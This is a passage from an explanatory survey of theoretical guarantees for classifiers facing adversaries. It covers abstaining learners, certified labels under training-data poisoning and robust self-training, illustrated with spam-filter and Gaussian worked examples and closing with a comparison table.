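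They also prove that a learner inevitably does worse when it doesn't know the honest distribution. In their construction, the stream consists of about √T blocks, each with its own distribution, and only one block, chosen at random, is honest. About one input in √T is positive, and the learner can't recognise it in advance. If the learner abstains, the chance that the input was honest is about 1/√T, and if it guesses, the chance of a mistake is of the same order. The expected total of mistakes and abstentions on honest inputs is therefore of order √T over T inputs, even with a VC dimension of 1.

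In *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, Yu and Blanchard (2026) gave the first method that works for every class of finite VC dimension without knowing the distribution. The method requires the adversary to choose all injected inputs in advance. Blanchard and colleagues then found that the best possible trade-off in this setting is of order T^α mistakes and dT^(1−α) honest abstentions, for any α from 0 up to 1. Balancing the two gives √(dT) of each. With d = 10 and a million messages, that is about 3,200 of each (ignoring constants), or 0.3% of the stream.

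Guarantees are much weaker when the adversary reacts to the learner. For linear classifiers with p features and T messages, Blanchard and colleagues' bounds include the factor p⁵ log⁵ T. The bounds show that the error rate eventually falls to zero, but with ten features and a million messages, this factor is far larger than the number of messages, so they give no useful limit on the error rate.

These guarantees also require the correct label after every prediction, including predictions on the attacker's messages, and a semi-supervised learner doesn't get that feedback. The labels must also fit some rule in the class exactly. SpamBayes had correct labels for the dictionary messages, but it misclassified legitimate mail because it combined word scores instead of eliminating rules that contradicted the labels.

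A low total number of mistakes also doesn't protect any particular message. An attacker can inject thousands of inputs to make the learner misclassify one honest message, which adds only one mistake to the total. Edelman and Goel use this to explain why halfspaces in the plane are learnable in their model, even though an attacker who adds correctly labelled examples can make any ordinary learner of halfspaces misclassify a chosen target.

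### Certified labels from poisoned data

*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) offers a guarantee for individual predictions. Its learner certifies that a label is correct as long as the attacker has corrupted no more than a stated amount of the training data. The certificate holds even if the attacker knew the test input in advance and designed the attack around it.

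The threshold example shows how such certificates are possible. Suppose the training scores are 0.01 apart, with legitimate messages up to 0.40 and spam from 0.50 on, and the attacker may have altered up to five examples. The true rule then makes at most five mistakes on the training data. A threshold just above 0.35 makes exactly five, because it labels the messages from 0.36 to 0.40 as spam, and a threshold of 0.55 also makes five. Every threshold that makes at most five mistakes gives the same labels to scores up to 0.35 and from 0.55 on, so the filter can certify those labels. Allowing for five altered examples doubles the width of the region where the filter abstains, from 0.1 to 0.2.

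In the setting of Kearns and Li's malicious-noise limit, an attacker can make two rules look equally good, so the learner has to guess. The learner here abstains instead. But a certified label may be wrong if the attacker has altered more examples than the user allowed for, such as six when the user allowed for five.

*Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (2024) contrasts these certificates with the more common kind, which guarantee only that a limited attack could not have changed the prediction. A prediction can meet that guarantee and still be wrong, for instance if the filter has always misclassified a certain newsletter. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) describes certifying correctness as more demanding than the problem it studies, which is learning with low error when the attacker targets a particular input.

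Balcan and colleagues give polynomial-time algorithms that achieve the stronger guarantee for linear separators when the inputs follow a log-concave distribution, such as a Gaussian.

The number of corrupted examples is harder to limit if the training set includes pseudo-labels. In the attack on the small shop, for example, eight added messages led to 50 wrong labels. With pseudo-labels, the allowance must therefore cover the errors an attack can cause as well as the messages the attacker sends.

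### Small changes to each input

Some attackers can change an input only slightly, such as by shifting each pixel's brightness a little. The correct label then stays the same, so a classifier can aim to be right without abstaining. Its robust accuracy is the share of test inputs it classifies correctly under every allowed change. This assumption suits images better than mail, where a small change can alter the correct label.

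Robustness generally takes more training data than ordinary accuracy. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) examines why, using a model from Schmidt and colleagues in which each class is a Gaussian cloud. In a version with round numbers, each example has 10,000 features. Every feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 10, and the learner doesn't know which class has the +1. The learner multiplies each labelled example by its label (+1 or −1), averages the results to get a weight for each feature, and classifies new examples by the weighted sum of their features.

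The correct weights are all +1 or −1. With four labelled examples, the error in each weight has a standard deviation of 5, so the weights are mostly noise. But over 10,000 features the errors largely cancel. The weighted sum favours the correct class by 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 5,100, so the classifier is wrong only 2.5% of the time.

Suppose an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.25, a fortieth of its standard deviation. The attacker moves every feature against the sign of its weight, so the errors in the weights no longer cancel. The weights average about 4.1 in absolute value, so the attack shifts the sum by about 10,200. This removes the whole margin, and the classifier is wrong about half the time. With correct weights, the same attack would shift the sum by only 2,500. The learner needs about 19 labelled examples to reduce its error under attack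 to 2.5%, almost five times as many as it needed to reach that error without an attack.

Pseudo-labels can replace the extra labelled examples. Suppose the classifier trained on four examples labels 1,000 new ones and gets 2.5% of them wrong. Averaging over these examples reduces the random error from 5 to about 0.3. It also shrinks the correct part of every weight by about 5%, but this doesn't affect decisions. The new classifier is almost never wrong under the same attack. Carmon and colleagues prove more generally that, in this model, self-training achieves high robust accuracy with no more labels than high ordinary accuracy requires.

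*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) describes robust self-training, a procedure used on real images. An ordinary classifier first learns from the labelled data and labels the unlabelled data. A second classifier then trains on both sets with a method designed for robustness, typically by learning from the most damaging allowed version of each example. The ordinary classifier supplies the labels because it is usually more accurate on unaltered inputs.

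Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10 and exceeded the best previous robust accuracy by more than five percentage points. On a dataset of house numbers, unlabelled images raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points, within one point of the gain from the same images with their true labels. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) independently reported similar results, with a method that achieved over 95% of the improvement that true labels would have given on standard datasets. These comparisons are with the best methods of 2019, so they show that unlabelled data helped but not how robust current models are.

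The method protects against altered test inputs, but not against poisoned training data. In the Gaussian example, an attacker who knows the first classifier could supply 50 of the 1,000 unlabelled examples and give every feature a value of +20 or −20, about two standard deviations from the mean. The attacker can set more than 95% of the features to point to one class and use the rest to make the first classifier choose the other. If so, those 50 examples roughly cancel the contribution of the 950 genuine ones, and the final classifier is wrong about half the time even on unaltered inputs. Examples this extreme would be easy to detect, but the theorem doesn't include a check for them.

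### What each guarantee requires

The guarantees differ mainly in which part of the data the adversary may control.

| Result | Adversary controls | What must stay clean | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues: rejecting single inputs | Every test input, with full knowledge of the classifier | Training labels and the true rule | Few errors in the batch and few rejections of honest inputs |
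| Klivans and colleagues: accepting or refusing a batch | The distribution of test inputs | Labelled training data from a convenient distribution | Low error if the learner accepts, and acceptance if nothing has shifted |
| Goel and colleagues: abstaining in a stream | Any number of injected inputs | Every label, and the source of honest inputs | Few mistakes in total and few abstentions on honest inputs |
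| Balcan and colleagues: certified labels | A limited amount of training data, and the choice of target | The rest of the training data | Every certified label is correct |
| Carmon and colleagues: robust self-training | A small change to each test input | Labelled and unlabelled training data | High robust accuracy without abstaining, proved only for the Gaussian model |

Robust self-training is the only one of the five methods that learns from pseudo-labels, and the only one that needs clean unlabelled data. Rejectron and the batch learner can use unlabelled inputs from an adversary because they use those inputs only to decide when to abstain.
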